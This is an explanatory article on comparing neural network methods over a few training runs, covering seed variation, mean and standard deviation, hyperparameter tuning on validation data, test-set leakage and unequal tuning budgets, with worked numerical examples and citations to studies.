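# Comparing neural models over a few training runs: hyperparameter selection, mean and standard deviation, and what five runs can show

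## What "mean ± standard deviation over five runs" refers to

Researchers compare neural networks mostly by test score, such as the percentage of images a network labels correctly. Many papers report scores in the form "84.34 ± 0.43 (five runs)". The 84.34 is the mean score of five networks trained with the same program, data and settings. The 0.43 is usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far the five scores lie from their mean. When a paper proposes a new technique, the main evidence that the technique works better is often a table with one such entry for it and one for each competitor.

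Researchers train the same neural network five times because running the same training program on the same data usually gives different results.

### Why the same training gives different scores

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The program measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this thousands of times with new batches. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in this process: the initial weights, the shuffled order of the examples, random alterations of the examples (such as flipping an image left to right), random operations inside the network during training, and small irregularities in the low-level arithmetic.

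A tiny difference in a network's starting weights can change its final accuracy. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image network in a fully repeatable way and reached 90.0% accuracy. They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent and trained again. After three passes through the training data, the two networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%. The altered network finished at 90.12%. This gain of about 0.1 points did not come from a better technique, but papers do report improvements of about that size.

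Most of the randomness in training comes from a random number generator, which turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of examples, so changing it changes both. Some researchers use separate seeds for separate purposes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, uses a "train seed" for a language model's initial weights and a "data seed" for the order of its training data. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because the arithmetic in some software libraries for graphics processors varies slightly from one run to the next. Switching off this variation in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested reduces speed by roughly 15%.

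How much scores vary between runs depends on the task and the training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the longest of four training lengths, the SD between runs was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found much more variation when they further trained existing language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they blamed disappointing accuracy on their training text and built five more collections of it. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. They compare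 this test to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

### Training, validation and test data

A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so researchers score it on data it did not train on. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the usual split into three sets. The program adjusts the weights on the training set. The developers make their choices using scores on the validation set (also called the development set), and they use the test set once, at the end.

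Developers need more than two sets of data because they have to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. These include the number of layers in the network and the learning rate, which controls how large a step the program takes when it changes the weights. The weights themselves are learned from the data. Choosing hyperparameters is called tuning, and the textbook treats it as a form of learning in its own right. Each time a developer changes a setting in response to a validation score, a little information about the validation data leaks into the design. One such change does no harm, but after many, the network does better on the validation set than it will on new data, so the developers need a separate set that has played no part in any decision.

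*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) says in a footnote that the seed is not a hyperparameter and that every run should have a different one. A researcher could tune the seed like any other setting, but varying it shows how much the score changes through luck alone, and picking the luckiest seed discards that information.

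### A method and a trained model

Each run produces a trained model, which is a particular set of weights. The method is the whole procedure that produced it. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) similarly distinguishes a "model" from a "learning approach", which includes the network architecture, the optimization algorithm and the rest of the set-up. One method can produce any number of models, some better than others.

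Whether the trained classifier or the learning algorithm matters depends on the goal. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an example of each. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the instrument, so it wants the best single classifier it can get. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm instead, because the filter trains again on each customer's own mail and the company will never see most of the resulting models.

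Research papers are nearly always in the position of the e-mail company, because their readers will train the recipe again, often on other data. Yet the evidence sometimes concerns only the models. Reimers and Gurevych object that people often conclude from a superior model that the approach behind it is superior. One of their examples is a 2017 contest on judging sentence similarity, whose organizers called the winning team's model "the best overall system".

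There is some disagreement about how much belongs to the recipe. Jordan counts everything except the seed, with the hyperparameters already at fixed values. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, go further and include the search for the hyperparameters. In their notation the complete pipeline is

P(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S)),

where S is the data available for training and validation, HOpt is the tuning procedure, which returns hyperparameters, and Opt is the training procedure, which takes the data and those hyperparameters and returns a model. Both steps involve chance. The wider definition fits the claims of most papers better, since anyone who takes a method to a new task will have to tune it again.

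On either definition, the score of one run is a random draw from the distribution of scores that the method can produce. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the quality of run s as μ + aₛ. Here μ is the method's expected score, averaged over all possible runs, and aₛ is the run's random deviation from μ, which is zero on average. The measured score contains a further error, because the test set is only a sample of the examples that the model could meet. Researchers cannot observe μ, but they can estimate it from five runs.

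### The usual procedure

With these terms, the procedure behind an entry like "84.34 ± 0.43" has six steps.

1. The researchers split the data into a training, a validation and a test set, or adopt the split that comes with a public benchmark.
2. For each method, they train networks with various hyperparameters and score them on the validation set.
3. They keep the hyperparameters with the best validation score and make no further changes.
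4. They train the method n times with these hyperparameters, each time with a new seed. Often n is five.
5. They score each of the n trained models once on the test set.
6. They report the mean and the SD of the n test scores.

Once the hyperparameters are fixed, many researchers add the validation data to the training data for the final runs, which gives the network more to learn from. Repetition is the step that researchers most often skip or fail to report. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers studies that predict which parts of a program contain faults. The most common number of replications was one, in 26 studies. Of the 83 studies that repeated either whole experiments or only the split of the data, 32 reported any measure of spread.

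The symbol ± is also ambiguous. Some authors put the SD after it and others the standard error, which is smaller and describes the uncertainty of the mean. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS now has authors fill in a checklist, under which they should state which of the two their error bars show and which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the initial weights or the split of the data. Another item covers the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them.

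### An example with two methods

Suppose a researcher has followed the six steps for an established method A and a new method B. The numbers are invented percentages of correct answers on one test set, listed in the order of the seeds.

| Seed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| 4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Mean | 84.34 | 84.94 |
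| SD | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The mean of method A is the sum of its scores divided by their number: 421.7 / 5 = 84.34. For the SD one subtracts this mean from each score, which gives −0.24, 0.26, −0.54, 0.56 and −0.04. The squares of these deviations are 0.0576, 0.0676, 0.2916, 0.3136 and 0.0016, and they add up to 0.732. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives the variance, 0.183, and its square root is the SD, 0.43. As a formula, with x̄ for the mean of the scores xᵢ,

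SD = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

We divide by four rather than five because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five scores, which is the number closest to them in squared distance. The true mean μ is almost certainly different, so the squared deviations come out a little too small, and the smaller divisor corrects for this on average. The choice would hardly matter with thousands of scores, but here dividing by five would give 0.38. This is an easy mistake to make. *Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh course note, points out that the variance function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by n unless the user sets an option.

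Method B is ahead by 0.60 points on average, but method A leads with seed 2 (84.6 against 84.5) and with seed 4 (by 0.2 points). A researcher who had trained each method once, with either of those seeds, would have reported the opposite ranking.

### Four terms from statistical testing

Two equally good methods will almost never have exactly the same mean over five runs. A statistical test is a way to judge whether a gap like 0.60 is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Descriptions of such tests use four terms.

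The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no difference, which here means that A and B have the same expected score. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. Researchers conventionally call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

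The false positive rate is how often a test indicates a difference between methods that are actually equal. The threshold of 0.05 is meant to keep this rate at 5%, but with few runs the rate for some tests is not 5%. Power is how often a test detects a true difference of a given size. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of runs, and falls as the spread between runs grows. According to Colas and colleagues, researchers generally choose the number of runs to reach 80% power.

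People often misread p-values. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of these concepts, two of which are especially relevant to five-run tables. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. A large p-value does not show that two methods are equal, because with few runs and a wide spread, even a large true difference can fail to reach significance. Knopov and Shvai complain that claims of equal performance often rest on a nonsignificant result from two or three runs per method.

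### Three meanings of "better"

A sentence like "B is better than A" can answer at least three questions, and they call for different evidence.

The maker of the blood-cell instrument needs to know whether one trained model is better than another on new data. The weights are final, so the luck of training no longer matters, and the uncertainty comes from the limited size of the test set. One run of each method is enough if the test set is large. The Edinburgh course note warns that this kind of error bar describes one fitted model and doesn't show whether the method would work well if trained again. In the example, the model from method A's seed 4 (84.9) might well be a better choice than the one from method B's seed 2 (84.5), whatever the two methods' means are.

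When the question is whether a method is better on average, the evidence consists of runs. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) tells beginners to settle the "unit of analysis", meaning what counts as one independent observation, before they calculate anything. In his example, a simulation of a million data packets in a single run is one observation of the experiment. Similarly, if the test set in our example holds 10,000 images, the researcher still has only five observations of method A and five of method B. Even with more runs, as Knopov and Shvai note, runs that all share one test set measure the average difference on that test set, which may differ slightly from the difference on fresh data.

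A p-value does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. The *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* review of 2026 repeats the American Statistical Association's warning that statistical significance is not the same as practical importance. With enough runs, even a difference of 0.02 points could become significant. How large a difference matters depends on how the model will be used and on the effort and computer time it needs. If two models perform almost equally, the Edinburgh note suggests, one might choose the model that is easier to maintain or needs less computer time. In Knopov and Shvai's approach, the researcher sets a margin before the experiment, and any difference below it counts as practically irrelevant. The observed gap of 0.60 between A and B would be just large enough to matter with a margin of half a point, but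 not with a margin of one point, even if the researcher could be certain that the gap was real.

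## Choosing hyperparameters on validation data

Researchers choose the hyperparameters before starting the five runs in a results table, and that choice can change a score by more than the method does. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed one number, the learning rate, in a widely copied recipe for training language models. A small model then needed about half as much training to reach the same quality. Several papers had used the unchanged recipe as their baseline, the established method they compared against, and had credited gains of about this size to their own techniques.

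### The selection step by step

Suppose the researcher in our example is about to tune methods A and B. A sound procedure has five steps, which she carries out for each method.

1. She writes down the search space and the budget. The search space lists the hyperparameters to vary and a range for each, such as a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1. A configuration is one choice of values for all of them. Her budget is 20 configurations.
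2. She trains each configuration with several tuning seeds, say 101, 102 and 103, and averages the three validation scores. This takes 60 runs.
3. She keeps the configuration with the best average and freezes it.
4. She trains this configuration again with seeds that played no part in the tuning. In the example these are seeds 1 to 5.
5. She scores the five new models once on the test set and reports the results, whatever they are. If she dislikes them and goes back to change a setting, she has begun to tune on the test set.

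The tuning takes 60 of the 65 runs, so it matters how she picks the configurations. A grid search tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter, and the number of combinations grows fast with each added hyperparameter. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) calculate that three values for each of seven hyperparameters already mean 2,187 runs. Random search draws each configuration at random from the ranges. In *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) prefer random search unless there are few enough hyperparameters to search exhaustively. Automatic tuning programs may use earlier results to pick the next configuration, or give every configuration a short training run and continue only with the promising ones.

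### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Many training programs also use the validation set to choose which weights to keep from each run. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and score each one on the validation data. With early stopping, training ends once the score has not improved for a certain number of passes through the training data, and the program keeps the best checkpoint.

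The stopping rule is part of the method, so the researcher fixes it along with the other hyperparameters. The researcher then applies the rule separately to each final run's checkpoints, so the five runs may stop at different points. This is fine as long as the rule uses only validation scores.

Early stopping conflicts with the habit of adding the validation data to the training data for the final runs, because no held-out examples remain for deciding when to stop. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) faced this conflict in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, which compares ten methods for predicting the time until an event such as a death. After tuning, they retrained the methods that do not learn in rounds on the training and validation data together, but kept the neural network checkpoints that early stopping had chosen. The retrained methods therefore learned from a quarter more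 examples, which gave them a slight advantage. A researcher can avoid this by recording how long training lasted during tuning and using that fixed length for the final runs.

Comparing two methods partway through training is riskier. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the error curves of two methods can cross several times as it falls. They recommend comparing only the final checkpoints.

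### Why the winning validation score is too high

The highest validation score in a search usually overstates how good its configuration is. Suppose all 20 configurations have a true score of 84.0, and each measured score differs from that by random noise with an SD of 0.4. The researcher keeps the highest of the 20 scores, which is the highest only because of noise.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, which *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) sets out. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The highest of n independent scores is at most x only if all n of them are, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself n times, or F(x)ⁿ. From this one obtains the average of the highest score,

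E[max] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where f is the probability density that belongs to F. For 20 scores from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the result lies 1.87 SDs above the mean. With an SD of 0.4 that is 0.75 points, so the winner will show a validation score of about 84.75 on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations: it is 0.47 points for five and 1.00 for a hundred.

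In practice some configurations are better than others, and a clearly better one can win without much luck. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained the winners of a large automatic search with new seeds. The winning validation scores were about one SD better than the average of the reruns. The search had tried about 1,500 configurations for one of the models, and if these had all been equally good, the gap would have been more than three SDs.

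A configuration can get a high validation score by luck, through a good seed or because the validation set happens to contain examples that suit it. Suppose the seed contributes an SD of 0.32 and the validation examples an SD of 0.24. The variances add, so the total SD is √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.4, as before. Each source contributes to the winner's excess in proportion to its variance, so about 0.48 of the 0.75 points come from lucky seeds and 0.27 from lucky examples.

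Retraining with new seeds but scoring on the same validation set would remove only 0.48 points of the excess. Scoring the old model on new data would remove only 0.27, because that model really is better than the other models, even though the method that produced it is no better. The procedure therefore requires both new seeds and new data. Averaging over five tuning seeds reduces only the seeds' share of the noise, which lowers the expected excess from 0.75 to 0.52 points. All these figures assume that each configuration's luck is independent of the others'. Similar configurations tend to get the same examples right, which makes the excess smaller.

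### Why the test set has to stay untouched

The researcher picks the winning configuration without looking at the test set, so the configuration's luck on the test examples averages out to zero over many such experiments. In the example with 20 equal configurations, the final test scores would average 84.0, the true value.

This figure describes the configuration the researcher chose, which may not be the best one in the search space. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for the score of the truly best option when the measurements of each option are noisy. This hardly matters for comparing methods, since people who adopt a method will also have to use whatever configuration their own tuning finds.

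When a researcher uses test scores to choose hyperparameters, the test score she reports is inflated. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this effect on 13 public datasets, using a simple classifier with two hyperparameters rather than a neural network. In one version, they tuned the hyperparameters once on all the data and kept them fixed for every split into training and test data. In the other, they tuned the hyperparameters again for each split, using only the training data.

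Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on every one of the 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. The difference ranged from 0.02 percentage points to 1.19 points, the latter on a breast cancer dataset. On that dataset, three different classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tuned correctly were only 0.22 points apart. A researcher who tuned just one of the classifiers on all the data could easily have concluded that it was the best.

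Giving every method the same unfair advantage can still bias a comparison, because some methods benefit more than others. Cawley and Talbot tested this with another common shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median settings for all the splits. On a dataset called "heart", the shortcut lowered the error of one classifier by 1.01 points and that of another by 0.27. The benefit differed significantly between these two classifiers on five of the 13 datasets, and the same classifier gained more each time. In a further experiment, the shortcut helped most when the tuning procedure was least reliable.

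Test data can also leak into the design slowly, through a research community. Ulmer and colleagues warn that people who try to beat a public benchmark for years will unintentionally overfit to its test set, even if each of them follows the rules.

### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

The advice to use new seeds for the final runs matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards and scores vary a lot between seeds. Eimer and colleagues tested three automatic tuning tools in this setting, each with a search budget equal to ten full training runs. For Acrobot, a task that requires swinging up a jointed arm, they report a cost, so lower is better. With a single tuning seed, one of the tools found configurations with an average cost of 71, but on ten new seeds these averaged 341. The cost for random search rose less, from 78 to 137.

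Using more tuning seeds helped only up to a point. With three, the configurations from random search had a cost of 88 during tuning and 99 on new seeds, so the gap between tuning and new seeds had nearly closed. With five, the cost on new seeds rose to 117. Eimer and colleagues think scoring each configuration on many seeds makes the search harder. On larger tasks, they tuned on five seeds and tested on ten new ones.

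*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which researchers choose hyperparameters on two of six tasks and then evaluate them on all six. The overall conclusions varied more when the researchers chose with three seeds than with a hundred, which is a reason not to use too few seeds at this stage.

Eimer and colleagues recommend that papers list both the tuning seeds and the test seeds. They think the worst case is a paper that reports a new method on the seeds used to tune it and the baselines on new seeds. Keeping the two sets apart is easy. The program in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds 100,000 to every seed number during tuning, so that tuning and evaluation never share a seed. For image classifiers like Jordan's, whose scores vary little between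 runs, separate seeds improve the accuracy of the reported results less, but there is no reason not to use them.

### Unequal tuning budgets

New seeds and an untouched test set keep each method's score unbiased, but the comparison is still unfair if one method is tuned more than the other. If a researcher tries 100 configurations for method B and five for method A, she will probably find better settings for B, and B's test score will be higher for that reason alone.

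*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning could only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Readers can apply this rule only if they know the budgets, which most papers did not give. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% reported the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the ranges.

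It is also unclear what counts as an equal budget. Dodge and colleagues tuned two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a convolutional network, with 50 configurations each. Training took 1.56 seconds for the logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different hardware, so the network used 25 times as much computing time for the same number of trials.

### The expected best score for a given budget

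Instead of settling on one budget, Dodge and colleagues propose to show how the result depends on it. Suppose a researcher has tried N configurations of a method by random search. She can use the N validation scores to estimate the best score she would have found with a smaller budget of n configurations. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as v(1), v(2), …, v(N), the estimate is

expected best score = Σ v(i) · [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ ], summed over i from 1 to N.

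As with the lucky winner, a randomly drawn score is at most v(i) with an estimated probability of i/N, so the best of n draws is at most v(i) with probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting ((i−1)/N)ⁿ gives the probability that the best draw is exactly v(i). The formula then averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the researcher has tried five configurations of each method, and the validation scores are as follows.

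- Method A: 82.0, 83.0, 83.5, 84.0, 84.5
- Method B: 75.0, 80.0, 83.0, 84.5, 85.5

Method A works reasonably well with almost any setting, while method B can do better but is easy to set badly. For a budget of two, the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and method A gets 82.0 · 0.04 + 83.0 · 0.12 + 83.5 · 0.20 + 84.0 · 0.28 + 84.5 · 0.36 = 83.88.

| Budget (configurations) | Method A | Method B |
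|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.40 | 81.60 |
| 2 | 83.88 | 83.64 |
| 3 | 84.10 | 84.43 |
| 5 | 84.29 | 85.02 |

Method A is ahead when one or two configurations are tried, and B is ahead with three or more. Someone who can try only one or two should choose A, even though B has the better final score. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with their text classifiers, where logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten configurations and the convolutional network had the higher one for larger budgets.

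The formula requires independent random draws, so it does not work for configurations that someone picked by hand after seeing earlier results. It also cannot predict results for more than N trials. Its values are validation scores and contain the excess described above, so they can't replace a test score.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives values that are too low on average, and showed a case with 25 configurations in which it led to the wrong ranking. The values are too low because the formula allows the same configuration to come up twice among the n draws. Their alternative considers only sets of n different configurations and is correct on average. The choice of formula matters in our small example. For a budget of two, the corrected version gives 84.00 for A and 84.15 for B, so B is already ahead.

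Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, still recommend the original formula, even though the corrected one is right on average. In their simulations, the corrected estimates varied more and had larger errors, and in a comparison of two real text classifiers they led to the wrong ranking more often. The two formulas differ most when n is close to N and hardly at all when N is large, so the simplest remedy is to try many more configurations than the budget one wants to describe.

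### Rankings that changed after retuning

Several research groups have redone published comparisons, tuning all the methods with equal care. Melis and colleagues did this for language models in 2017, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On a standard collection of news text, earlier papers had reported a best perplexity of 69.0 for the LSTM, a network design from 1997. Two newer designs had reached 65.4 (the recurrent highway network) and 62.4 (a design found by automated search).

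Melis and colleagues tuned all three designs with the same automatic program and limited each to 24 million weights. The LSTM reached 58.3, the automated design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three improved, but the LSTM, the oldest, improved most and moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues suspect that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it well, as inventors tend to do. They consider differences above 1.0 reliable in their setting, which includes the LSTM's lead over the highway network. On a third dataset the three designs performed almost equally well.

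Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. For each variant and dataset, they tried 100 random configurations and retrained the best one 50 times with new seeds. No variant was best on every dataset. WGAN GP, for example, scored best on celebrity photographs and worst on handwritten digits. A weak variant with a large tuning budget could beat a strong variant with a small one, and most variants reached similar scores when the budget was large enough.

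Lucic and colleagues chose the winning configurations by comparing the generated images with images from the test set, when they should have used validation images. Using 50 new seeds removed the bias from lucky seeds, but not the bias from choosing configurations that happened to suit those test images. The remaining bias is probably small, because their measure changed little from one sample of 10,000 images to another.

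Nearly a decade later, Wen and colleagues found the same problem in language model training. They compared eleven optimizers, the rules by which a training program changes the weights. AdamW is the usual choice, and papers on newer optimizers had claimed that their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. For each optimizer, Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the validation error, stopping when no change helped. They then calculated how much more training data AdamW needed to reach the same error as the other optimizers.

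No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion weights. The newer optimizers are therefore better, but by much less than their inventors reported. The ranking among them is less certain. Another careful study from the same period found different optimizers to be best, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to the number of examples processed in each step and partly to differences in tuning.

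Dening and colleagues studied survival models, where poor tuning had hurt the newer methods. Earlier comparisons had mostly concluded that no method consistently beats the Cox model, a statistical method from 1972. But many of them had left out neural networks, and one had included three without tuning them. Dening and colleagues tuned the networks and the other methods on 49 datasets. The networks did well on large datasets and badly on those with more variables than observations, so the earlier conclusion holds only for some kinds of data.

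They also varied the score they used to choose hyperparameters. One was the concordance index, which measures how well a method ranks patients by risk. When they selected by this index, or by the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, the methods predicted survival times better than a trivial baseline in only about half the cases. When they selected by the error in the predicted times, the share rose to 72%. Researchers who care about a particular score should therefore tune for it, and a paper should name the score used for tuning.

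### Two meanings of "fixed hyperparameters"

Researchers often report that they fixed the hyperparameters, which can mean two things. Some run every method with the same setting, such as a learning rate of 0.001. Others tune each method separately and then use its best setting for all of its final runs.

A shared setting favours the method it was chosen for. That is the baseline if the setting comes from the established recipe, and the new method if researchers chose the setting while developing it. Wen and colleagues suspect that the second case happened in many papers on optimizers. Even closely related optimizers can need quite different settings. The best weight decay, a hyperparameter that controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value would leave at least one of them badly tuned.

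Settings can also fail to carry over between datasets. Melis and colleagues trained an LSTM on a collection of Wikipedia articles using settings they had tuned on the news text, and it reached a perplexity of 83.2. When they tuned the settings on the Wikipedia text, a model of the same size and depth reached 69.1.

Separate tuning avoids this problem. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) used it to compare the standard LSTM with eight variants, because each might need different settings to perform well. But separate tuning favours methods with larger tuning budgets and those for which researchers already know good hyperparameter ranges. With equal budgets, it also favours methods with few hyperparameters, because the same number of trials covers a small search space more thoroughly. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair, since anyone who uses the method will face the same search.

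Tuning more hyperparameters also makes it easier to overfit chance patterns in the validation data. Cawley and Talbot showed this with two versions of their classifier, a simple one with a single scale setting for all input variables and a flexible one with a separate setting for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so its best possible setting is at least as good. On the "heart" data, the flexible version scored better during tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

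To support the claim that B is a better method than A, a paper should tune each method separately with the same budget. Using the same hyperparameters for both shows only what happens when someone replaces A with B in an existing training setup and changes nothing else. This is useful to people who cannot tune, but a paper should not present it as a general comparison. With either approach, each method's final five runs all use hyperparameters from a single search, so their spread does not include the variation between searches.

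## Why repeated runs differ, and what fixed hyperparameters hide

The five final runs share their hyperparameters and usually also their data split and test set. Chance affects all these choices and raises or lowers the five scores together, so their SD does not measure this effect.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What chance decides | Does it change between five ordinary runs? |
|---|---|---|
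| Initial weights | Where training starts | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when | Yes |
| Augmentation | How the program alters each example | Yes |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network are off at each step | Yes |
| Processor arithmetic | The order of additions, and so the rounding errors | Yes, unless the researcher prevents it |
| Data split | Which examples the network learns from | No |
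| Test sample | Which examples the test set contains | No |
| Tuning | Which hyperparameters the search finds | No |

The initial weights matter because a network can fit the same data in many ways, and the starting point influences which one training finds. The data order matters because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the direction that lowers the error on the whole training set. Augmentation randomly alters examples, and dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Both add randomness deliberately, to keep the network from relying too heavily on particular details.

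Processor arithmetic is a less obvious source of variation. A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports an experiment in which a network was trained 1,000 times and only one operation, a kind of addition, could vary in this way. All 1,000 networks ended up with different weights. Software settings can fix the order on one type of processor, but results can still differ between types, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware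 Nondeterminism* (2024) explains. Another laboratory can therefore use the same seed and still get a model that makes different predictions.

The last three sources in the table usually stay the same across the five runs. The size of the test set determines how much luck the test sample contributes. If a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random test set of n questions has an SD of

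√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a model that is right 84.3% of the time, random sampling of test questions gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points with 10,000 questions and 1.15 points with 1,000. Tuning also depends on chance, so a second search would probably select different hyperparameters.

### Why tiny disturbances matter as much as large ones

Rounding errors alone can make repeated runs differ about as much as new initial weights do. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen trained a small network 100 times for each source of variation, holding the others fixed. The SD of the accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 for the data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding in the arithmetic. When all four changed at once, it was 0.26.

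If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the combined SD would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47. The measured value is much lower because training amplifies any difference between two runs, even the tiny change to a single weight described earlier. Changing a different weight in each run by that tiny amount produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together. Once two runs differ at all, they end up about as far apart as any other two runs, so further disturbances add little.

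The early part of training is not especially sensitive either. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let one source of randomness vary, and the final scores varied nearly as much as when it varied from the start. Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order therefore hardly reduces the spread between runs.

The effect of arithmetic seems to depend on the network and the score. Morin and Willetts (2020) found in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* that arithmetic alone produced more than 80% of the SD in their image classifiers' test error. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) got the opposite result with image generators in *The FID Lottery*. They scored each generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

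The SD of the FID was 0.44 when all sources varied and 0.05 when only the arithmetic did. The arithmetic changed the final weights by 5 to 6%, but the scores hardly differed. Among single sources, the random noise that this kind of training adds to the images at every step gave the largest SD, 0.34. The initial weights alone gave 0.29 and the data order 0.22. The effects of these three sources again overlapped, since their variances would add up to an SD of 0.50, more than the 0.44 measured when all sources varied.

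### How much the data and the tuning contribute

None of these experiments changed the data or the hyperparameters. Bouthillier and colleagues changed both, on five tasks:

- classifying the photographs in CIFAR-10
- marking which pixels of a photograph belong to which object
- judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- judging whether one short text implies another
- predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system

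For the two language tasks, they further trained BERT, a language model from 2018. They used a small network with a single hidden layer for the protein task.

They set the hyperparameters to reasonable values, then varied one source at a time, using 200 different seeds for each. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the available data and can draw the same example more than once. They trained the network on the drawn examples and took the test set from the rest, so each draw changed both the training data and the test data.

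To study the variation from tuning, they tested three search methods: random search, grid search and Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to pick the next configuration. Grid search normally involves no chance, but someone has to choose the grid's limits, so they shifted these slightly for each search. They ran 20 independent searches with each method, trying up to 200 configurations per search, and kept all other sources of variation fixed.

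Changing the data had the largest effect. Changing either the initial weights or the data order generally produced less than half as much variance. Half the variance corresponds to 71% of the SD, so the effect of the initial weights was still far from negligible. On average, the three search methods produced about as much variance as the initial weights. Together, the sources produced variation about as large as typical published improvements.

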